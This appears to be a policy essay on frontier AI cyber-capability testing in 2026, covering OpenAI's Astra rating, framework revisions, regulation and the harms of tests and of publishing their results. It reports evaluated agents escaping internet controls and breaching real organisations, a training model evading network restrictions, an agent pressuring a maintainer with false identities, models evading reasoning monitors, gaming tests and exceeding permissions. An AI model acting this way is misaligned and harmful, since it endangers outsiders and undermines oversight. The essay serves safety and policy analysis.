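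The model was GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, explains that the company had concluded the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert advice, that it could not rule out Critical abilities. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and promised to have outside organisations test the model before release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). After further tests, OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

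Some of the evidence appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better*. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also found that it could discover unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combine them to run code outside the browser's protective sandbox. This is strong evidence of a serious ability, but it is less clear that it amounts to exploits "of all severity levels" in many critical systems, so the rating still required judgment.

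OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming the rating. The public version helps with defensive work, such as checking code for weaknesses, but refuses more advanced requests, such as writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real.

Version 2, read literally, would have required OpenAI to halt completely until it had specified a Critical standard for safeguards. In August the company stopped much of its work but continued smaller training runs and Astra work that met the new security requirements. It had written in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was still in progress.

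OpenAI may well have had adequate safeguards by September, but version 2 contained no Critical standard that outsiders could check them against. In 2023 Mowshowitz had predicted that a developer in this position would add some safeguards, change its criteria and release the model anyway. This is close to what happened, although the safeguards were more substantial than he had implied. The extra monitoring alone added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

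### Releasing a stronger model with tighter limits

GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November alongside a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol, and OpenAI rated both Critical in cybersecurity. In one internal test, models had to exploit flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine that became public between June and August. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 53.5% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 31.5%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

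GPT-6.2 Sol scored 50.5%, almost as high as GPT-6.2 Astra, and costs developers a quarter as much per token. Restricting only the flagship model would therefore have achieved little.

Irregular found that GPT-6.2 Astra could discover and exploit unknown flaws in widely used systems. One flaw let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system without permission. But no model solved any of Irregular's 15 hardest challenges, which involve fully protected targets.

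OpenAI responded by making both models refuse more high-risk requests. It admitted that this would hinder some legitimate security research, and that the new models were less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted cybersecurity work. Of all the cases, this one has the clearest link between a test and a decision, because OpenAI made its product worse for some paying customers in response to a higher score.

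The tighter limits work only if users can't get around them. In early tests, the new models were easier to trick into breaking their rules than GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI adjusted when the new models refuse. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which reviews OpenAI's safety documentation, judges that this only partly solved the problem. It also points out that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

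OpenAI has a version of GPT-6 Astra for professionals, GPT-6 Cyber, which has fewer restrictions and is available only to vetted customers. OpenAI says it has helped develop working exploits for 588 previously unknown flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. OpenAI has sent 304 critical findings, with proposed repairs, to the maintainers of the affected software. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that there is little independent confirmation of these results. If they are right, restricted access delayed attackers, and defenders used the time to repair software.

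### Test results and accidents

OpenAI's decisions in 2026 are hard to attribute to a single cause because the Astra results arrived within weeks of an accident. In July, some of its other models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave both events as reasons for the company's new safeguards. The table separates the two reasons as far as the public accounts allow.

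| When (2026) | What OpenAI did | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Paused models in its research clusters that could run code or use tools able to reach the internet | Accident |
| 7 August | Paused Astra work that fell short of stricter security, and extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools | Test |
| August | Paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, and held back its largest planned run | Both |
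| September | Limited the public version of GPT-6 Astra | Test |
| From 20 September | Stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days | Accident |
| Autumn | Held back GPT-6.1 Astra | Test of behaviour |
| November | Tightened the default limits on GPT-6.2 | Test |

The accidents led to broader action. OpenAI rebuilt its research systems after the July break-in. On 20 September a model in training got past the company's network restrictions and gained limited internet access. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* describes the 11-day stop that followed, which covered all of OpenAI's most capable models. By November the company considered it responsible to train frontier models without any live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

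Test results usually led to narrower decisions about one model or one kind of request, partly because a test measures something specific. A result about Astra's hacking skills was a reason to restrict Astra, while a break-in by other models cast doubt on how OpenAI ran all its experiments.

The August pause in training belongs to neither group. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI told reporters its changes were not solely a response to the break-in. That is plausible, because version 2 required some action once a model looked likely to reach the Critical level. But nobody can know whether the company would have held back its largest training run without the public embarrassment a few weeks earlier.

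The GPT-6.1 Astra decision also depended on a different kind of test. OpenAI reportedly held the model back because it did not reliably stay within its permissions. That is a matter of propensity, and a test of how well the model could help an attacker would probably have missed it.

### The advice after Zero Energy

Governments use test results too. When the UK AI Security Institute published its Zero Energy results in December 2026, Peter Haigh of the NCSC advised British organisations to disconnect any service that doesn't need the internet, to deal with weaknesses "within hours, not days", and to take old systems offline if they can't be repaired or monitored. He also told them to practise isolating and recovering systems after an attack, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

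Haigh acknowledged that none of this was new and said only the urgency had changed. The test therefore affected the timetable more than the substance of the advice. Knowing that the timetable is shorter is still useful, because an organisation needs different staff and procedures to install a security update in an afternoon than in a week.

The advice came after the first attacks. By then, GPT-6 Astra had been available for almost three months, and the European Commission and Britain's pensions department had already reported attacks they linked to AI. The advice may still have come in time for the more serious danger the test simulated, in which an agent breaks into a well-protected network entirely by itself.

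Most organisations don't have to follow the advice. The NCSC had no public if-then commitment of its own, such as emergency funding to repair government systems if a model succeeded on a hardened range. Such a commitment would be much easier to agree on before the result than after it.

### Thresholds that move

An if-then commitment is worth little if the company can change the "if" or the "then" whenever a model gets close to triggering it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both made important changes to their rules.

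OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, covered persuasion as well as weapons and hacking. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion, and one critic wrote that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad to see the framework updated. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a problem for society and regulators (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI gave a similar explanation, writing that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the risks needed societal solutions.

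Version 2 also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. These conditions are fairly strict, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

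Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its original policy committed it to pause release and development if that was necessary to keep its safety promises, according to the Carnegie Endowment primer. Version 3.0 dropped the pledge to stop development whenever adequate safeguards were missing. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It replaced the pledge with a promise to publish plans for improving safety and regular reports on risk.

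The argument about competitors is reasonable, since a pause by one company doesn't make a rival's model safer. But it was equally true in 2023, when Anthropic first made the pledge. The pledge would matter most when the race is close and a model is dangerous, but the new policy doesn't require a pause in a close race.

To get round this problem, OpenAI has since proposed that the leading developers agree on shared capability thresholds and show that their safeguards are good enough before crossing each one, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. Careful companies would then lose less business to careless ones. For this to work, someone outside the companies would have to check their claims.

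Some revisions strengthen the rules. In September 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened its definitions of the most critical threats, and in April 2026 it added a new type of capability level to track. In September 2026 OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Its older rules had focused much more on release.

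Keeping every definition from 2023 would also be foolish, because nobody had seen a model like Astra then. A company could make its revisions easier to trust by publishing the verdicts under both the old and new rules for at least the first model affected. Readers could then see whether the revision changed the decision.

### What the law requires

In most places companies write their own thresholds, but some governments now oblige them to have thresholds and to follow their own policies.

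The European Union imposes the most direct duty to test. Its AI Act requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models there to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to reduce serious risks. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, restrict it or have it withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

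Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. The code, which METR quotes, calls for measurable levels of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one level that the model has not yet reached. OpenAI has signed the code. In cybersecurity, its newest models have reached Critical, the highest level in version 2, so version 2 alone would no longer satisfy the code.

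California's law, Senate Bill 53, has applied since January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, comply with that framework, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law doesn't prescribe a particular test or threshold, so a company with a vague framework has less to comply with. But a developer that doesn't follow its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

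New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish and follow safety plans and to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

Much of what makes a test useful is still voluntary. American companies set their own thresholds, and the UK AI Security Institute relies on developers' cooperation to test unreleased models. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI and five other technology companies signed in September 2026, includes a promise of outside assessment but is not legally binding. California and New York can punish a company for breaking its own rules, but those rules may no longer include a promise to pause.

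### The dispute over warning shots

In debates about AI, a warning shot is an alarming event that falls short of a catastrophe. Some people expect governments to act after one. Others expect everybody to interpret it to fit what they already believe, so that worried people become more worried and the rest attribute it to carelessness or publicity. The students Yudkowsky describes, who ignored the smoke, and the sceptics Righetti describes, who had a rebuttal to every biology test, both support the second view.

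The summer of 2026 was a good test of the two predictions. Within about a month, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached real systems during evaluations, and OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra.

In response, the White House secured its accord and OpenAI gave four outside groups much deeper access to its work. For example, METR is assessing alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the company Goodfire analyses models during training. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, evaluators can see unfinished versions of models, source code and training data where they need to. This resembles the deepest of the three levels of access that Charnock and colleagues proposed. ITPro attributes the agreements to political pressure, and OpenAI linked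 them to the accord.

California also sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, a claim that no court has yet tested.

People who expected little can point out that the strongest responses came from governments that were already concerned. California had a frontier AI law before the summer, and Britain had an institute testing models. The US federal government had been much less willing to regulate AI and settled for voluntary promises.

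Many countries were also badly prepared to respond. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using information up to the end of August and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. The August cutoff was too soon after July to measure the reaction, but the finding shows how few governments had a procedure for learning from an event like the Hugging Face break-in.

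The strongest form of the pessimistic view now looks wrong, because the summer's events slightly shifted the position of a government that had not been persuaded before. The break-ins probably had more influence than the test scores, because a break-in has a victim who can complain and leaves evidence that a prosecutor can use, while a score of 100% on a hacking test means little to someone who has never heard of the test.

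Test results alone seem to have the most influence on organisations that have decided beforehand how they would respond. OpenAI acted on the Astra results the day after it reached its conclusion, because it already had a threshold, a group responsible for judging whether it had been met and a list of possible responses. However, the accidents and test results of summer 2026 came so close together that they don't show how governments would have reacted to the results alone.

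## Harm done by the tests and by publishing them

Testing is worth doing only if its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, including any harm the tests do. Before 2026 that harm was mostly hypothetical. In late July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each found that agents in their own cyber tests had acted against real people or organisations. Publishing the results may also do harm, by teaching attackers, speeding up AI development or making people pay less attention over time.

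### Tests that reached outsiders

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models in the company's cybersecurity evaluations bypassed the controls that separated them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems, then parts of Hugging Face's. Most of the activity came from an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards.

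OpenAI could have stopped this earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. The behaviour had appeared more than two months before the break-in, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026).

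OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to review the incident, and they produced a 91-page analysis. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the review to events between 7 and 13 July. That left out the weeks in which the company had missed the warnings, so the public has only OpenAI's account of those weeks.

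The company has since extended its monitoring. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and staff must pause the activity if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to Help Net Security.

After OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs (Paganini, *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic says it found three incidents in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed, according to Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026). Without OpenAI's disclosure, these incidents might have stayed hidden for much longer.

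Anthropic blamed the incidents on a misconfigured test environment run by an outside company. It paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models for several weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. It also built a filter that blocks an agent's attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. IT Pro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* adds that outside testers must now keep Anthropic's models off the internet, monitor them continuously and check whether each task is possible.

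AISI published the most detailed figures about its own case. It was comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that in 10 of the runs, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
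|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but it admitted that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided only because somebody was careful.

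Agents misbehaved in about one in five of the Mythos 5 runs, but that is a poor estimate of how often the model would do so elsewhere. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used. AISI also contributed by deliberately allowing internet access, switching off the developers' cyber filters and giving no instruction to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the right instructions.

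AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of discovering the problem, but the agents had been acting against outsiders since 25 July. General security monitoring caught them, because AISI had no system for watching the evaluation as it ran. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said relying on detection after the fact "will not be enough".

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, about two months after the incident, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work. It had tightened its controls on internet access, which staff must now justify rather than grant by default. It had also introduced live monitoring, and it now designs tests on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions.

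### Whether the incidents count against testing

The tests put the software maintainer and the breached organisations at risk without their knowledge or consent, so the incidents are more serious than the lack of lasting damage suggests. A trial with human volunteers requires the participants' consent.

*Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes online critics who thought the danger was obvious and said AISI should never have given the models open internet access, particularly after the Hugging Face break-in. The dates support the critics, since AISI's agents first acted against outsiders four days after OpenAI's disclosure. AISI concedes that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

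The security company Irregular argues in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that some tests lose their purpose without internet access, since real attackers have it. Irregular has an interest in saying so, because it was the outside tester in incidents involving Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Its point about realism is still fair, but it doesn't justify unrestricted access. AISI's agents needed the internet mainly to download tools, and testers can supply those through a short list of permitted sites.

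Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. For the chance of any incident in that many runs to be at most 5%, the rate would have to be below about one in 2.7 million. Testers could not realistically confirm a rate that low by observing the model, so they need barriers that hold even when it misbehaves.

But ending misuse tests wouldn't have removed the danger. OpenAI's agents had shown the behaviour in its research environment since May, and the September incident that stopped its training did not involve a misuse test. Developers also let agents run code for training and everyday work. Anthropic blamed its incidents partly on the models, which were willing to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Customers' agents might have the same tendency, although OpenAI's technical report says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the Hugging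 Face activity as unsafe.

Testers knew the models were good at attacks, but the incidents also showed that nobody had properly tested how often the models would attack outsiders to finish a task. In March, AISI had published a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of a sandbox, which is an isolated test environment. In July no agent broke out of AISI's sandbox, because the agents could already do harm with the access AISI had given them.

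Testers can use a closed simulation to check whether a model tends to carry out unsanctioned attacks. On 28 September AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks through other people's software more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Testers should run this kind of propensity test before any capability test that needs the internet.

Pausing tests to make them safer has a drawback, because models keep improving in the meantime. At AISI's estimated rate of progress, the length of cyber task that models can complete grows by about a third in two months, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra while AISI's testing was paused. This is a reason to build secure test environments in advance rather than to test without them.

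Reforms at a few organisations don't protect the public from tests run by others. In October, agents in an evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs probed the website of Epoch AI, a research institute, and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) says the agents accessed no private data. The 2026 incidents are a strong argument against running capable agents on the open internet without live monitoring, but a weak argument against misuse tests in general.

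### Results that could help an attacker

An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information. Suppose testers find that an AI model can teach beginners to open a common lock. They can warn owners to buy a better lock by publishing the success rate. If they publish the model's instructions, they also show burglars how to open the old one.

Testers therefore leave some details out of what they publish. The researchers who reversed a drug-discovery program in 2022 withheld their method, and AISI says its work is too sensitive for it to publish its full methods and objectives. Testers may also withhold prompts and records of runs, which could contain dangerous answers or show users how to get them. Keeping the exact tasks secret also prevents developers from training a model on them, even by accident.

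When a result reveals a weakness that somebody can fix, the timing of publication matters. Before AISI published its incident report, it told GitHub, the software platform its agents had used, and the two removed what the agents had left behind. If AISI had published first, other people could have used it.

Even a bare score can help an attacker choose a model. AISI's comparison of open-weight models, for example, lists their success rates and prices. But an attacker can download the same models and test them, while most organisations that need protection will never run such a test. These organisations probably gain more from the comparison than attackers do.

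Leaving out details may protect less as models improve. In October AISI published tests of whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from limited information about them. As agents get better at this, describing a tool but withholding its code protects less.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. For example, a reader who saw only one of METR's three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon wouldn't know how uncertain that estimate was. One compromise is to let a few trusted reviewers see the sensitive material, as the journal did with the chemistry paper. This works only if the reviewers can choose what to examine, which METR and Redwood couldn't fully do at OpenAI.

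### Whether publishing speeds up AI

Some people in AI safety have worried that capability tests help developers more than they help anyone prepare. Paul Christiano (2023), who founded the Alignment Research Center, argued the opposite in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. He wanted testers to publish their tasks, their results and detailed discussions of what agents do well and badly. He would even have shared small improvements in agent design where these were hard to separate from the results. The centre's own evaluation team was more cautious, and left transcripts and the details of its agents out of its 2023 report.

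The argument starts from the claim that agents are a relatively safe way to build powerful AI. The agents Christiano had in mind work in steps that people can read and would mostly approve of. A good scaffold also lets developers reach a given level of ability with a weaker model. If agents are relatively safe for these reasons, it matters less that publishing speeds up work on them. He thought agents might become about as useful as people before anyone saw serious "reward hacking", in which a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted.

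This part is less convincing now that AISI and METR have so often caught models cheating in tests. Christiano could fairly reply that he was defending agents built from separate, readable parts, whereas developers now train whole agents by reinforcement learning. But then his reassurance doesn't cover many of the agents that testers now study.

He also argued that speeding up agents in 2023 would partly slow them down later, because easy improvements that somebody made early would no longer be available when investment grew. Suppose that publishing brings progress forward by one day now and gives back r days later, and that each later day is worth v of today's days for safety work. The net gain is

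G = r × v − 1

Christiano guessed that r was about 0.5, though he considered anything from 0 to 0.9 reasonable. He put v at about 2 for technical work, because researchers could study more dangerous systems directly, and higher for policy work. With r at 0.5 and v at 2, G is zero, which fits how he described himself, as ambivalent about speeding up agents. If r were only 0.25, a later day would have to be worth more than four of today's to justify the loss.

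He answered two objections to this part. The first was that progress has momentum, so speeding it up now would also speed it up later. He replied that both theoretical analysis and the previous ten years suggested the opposite. The second was that the most useful policy research comes from altruists, whose efforts won't grow much as AI becomes more powerful, so a day later on is worth no more than a day now. He found this implausible because the quantity and quality of such research had already risen.

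The calculation looks less favourable in 2026, even on his own assumptions. He expected r to be highest in areas with little funding and negative in areas with a lot. Developers now invest heavily in agents, so there are fewer neglected improvements left to use up. 2026 is also much closer to the dangerous period when he thought time would be most valuable, so losing a day does more harm.

Christiano's next premise was that understanding what models can do reduces risk. Developers who underestimate a model won't protect it properly, and even careful ones may choose precautions that are too weak. He thought a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk "by tens of percent", but admitted the effect was hard to measure.

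The AISI incident is a good example of what Christiano feared, since a cautious organisation gave its agents too much freedom because it underestimated what they would do with it. He also expected information about capabilities to be a major influence on policy unless there were major warning shots, which the break-ins of 2026 arguably were.

Finally, he argued that publishing improves understanding more than it speeds up development. Developers already know their models well, so outsiders learn the most from published results. The people pushing hardest for progress were already short of computing power and trained staff, so more enthusiasm would add little. Researchers also find many techniques independently. For example, within two months of GPT-3's release, several people separately discovered that making a model reason in steps helps.

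Christiano accepted that better tests might show researchers what to improve, but made "a wild guess" that the benefits of sharing were 5 to 10 times the harm. Even if he had overestimated the benefits threefold and underestimated the harm threefold, the two would be roughly equal, with a ratio between 0.6 and 1.1.

Three years later, his case for publishing results still looks strong. A developer learns little from hearing that its model completed a cyber range, but a hospital's security team may learn a great deal. The case for publishing agent designs and complete sets of tasks has weakened. Developers can use automatically scored tasks as training material, so a public test may directly help them build the ability it measures.

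### Too many alarms

If warnings are frequent, people might start to ignore them, which is sometimes called alarm fatigue. Even good tests can produce mostly false alarms if dangerous models are rare. Suppose that 10 out of 200 models are dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones but raises an alarm for 10% of the rest. It would raise 28 alarms, and only 9 would be correct. With a stricter threshold, the test might catch 70% of the dangerous models and raise an alarm for only 2% of the others. About 7 of its 11 alarms would then be correct, but it would miss three dangerous models instead of one.

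A low threshold makes sense for a company's own safeguards, which can do some good even if everyone else ignores them. It is riskier for public warnings, which depend on people continuing to believe them.

There is little evidence about whether this is happening. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that some commentators asked whether the 2026 incidents were a stunt to show off the companies' products. Others objected to calling models "rogue" when they were trying to complete their assigned task. These reactions show that some people were cynical, but not that earlier alarms had made them so. They also come from public commentators on AI, who may not be typical.

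A harmless stunt may instead persuade people that there is nothing to worry about. ChaosGPT gave viewers a reason to laugh at agents, but view counts and jokes don't show what those viewers concluded about later agents. The evidence on lawmakers is also inconclusive, because the events of summer 2026 came too close together to separate their effects.

Researchers could answer part of the question by showing some lawmakers a dramatic demonstration, others a plain summary of repeated tests, and a third group neither. They would have to repeat the warnings over several months and see whether the lawmakers' attention fell, because a single survey can't measure fatigue.

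Testers can at least avoid giving people good reasons for cynicism. AISI made it clear that its agents had not escaped from their sandbox, although claiming an escape would have drawn more attention. It also publishes less alarming results, which gives people more reason to trust its warnings. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported that the open-weight model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability.

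### Four ways to publish

Testers have to decide how much to publish, when, and to whom. The main choices each give up something different.

| Choice | Main advantage | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Anyone can check or repeat the test | Control over dangerous details, and the secrecy of the tasks |
| Summary only | People learn about the danger without the method | Outside checking, and often fair comparison between models |
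| Delayed publication | Defenders can repair weaknesses first | Warning time for everyone who isn't told early |
| Government only | Officials can act without informing attackers | Public warning, outside checking and pressure on developers |

Full publication suits harmless tasks and older tests that no longer distinguish between the best models. It lets outsiders find errors and evaluate models that the original team didn't have time to test. It is a poor choice for a test that contains working attacks or dangerous biology.

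A published summary can leave out details that customers need. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* described an earlier period in which AISI had tested 22 models without naming them and had published only two detailed evaluations. AISI had identified more than 62,000 harmful behaviours in 1.8 million attempts to get round the models' safeguards, or about 3.4% of attempts. A customer choosing a model would need to know whether that model's rate was 1% or 20%. The summary was still useful evidence that safeguards in general were weak, since every model had failed at least sometimes.

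Delaying publication works best when there is something specific to fix and a set publication date. Without a date, a developer can keep asking for more time. At AISI's estimated rate of progress, the newest models after a six-month delay can handle cyber tasks about 2.4 times as long as those the tested models could handle. Open-weight models have recently lagged closed ones by four to seven months, so a long delay could also mean that defenders learn about an ability only after anyone can download a model that has it.

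The American government moved towards secrecy in 2026. In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI kept testing models internally. In August, CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* mentioned reports that the administration would also keep private its new framework for evaluating models.

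There is a reasonable argument for keeping test results within government. Security agencies can compare them with secret intelligence about attackers, and can warn the operators of a power grid without making the weakness public. Companies may also share more if they expect it to stay out of the news. But most of the organisations that need to prepare are outside the government. Britain's advice after the Zero Energy test was useful largely because any company could read it and see the results behind it.

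Secrecy also makes it hard to know whether officials are ignoring a result or changing it for political reasons. HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* reports that critics have such worries, and that the centre had still not resumed its regular public assessments that autumn. Some of the centre's work could still reach the public through a foreign partner, as the joint report on Kimi K3 did, but that is an unreliable substitute for publishing at home.

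Keeping results within government also does not guarantee access to the models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. AISI published results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in December, so any refusal by OpenAI was temporary.

Testers can treat the parts of a result differently. They can promptly publish the success rates, the number of runs, the cost and the safeguards in place, because defenders need these and they reveal little about how to carry out an attack. They can withhold details of a repairable flaw until a fixed date, and let a few independent reviewers see the full records. Only material that would still be dangerous after any delay, such as a working method for making a weapon, needs to stay secret indefinitely.
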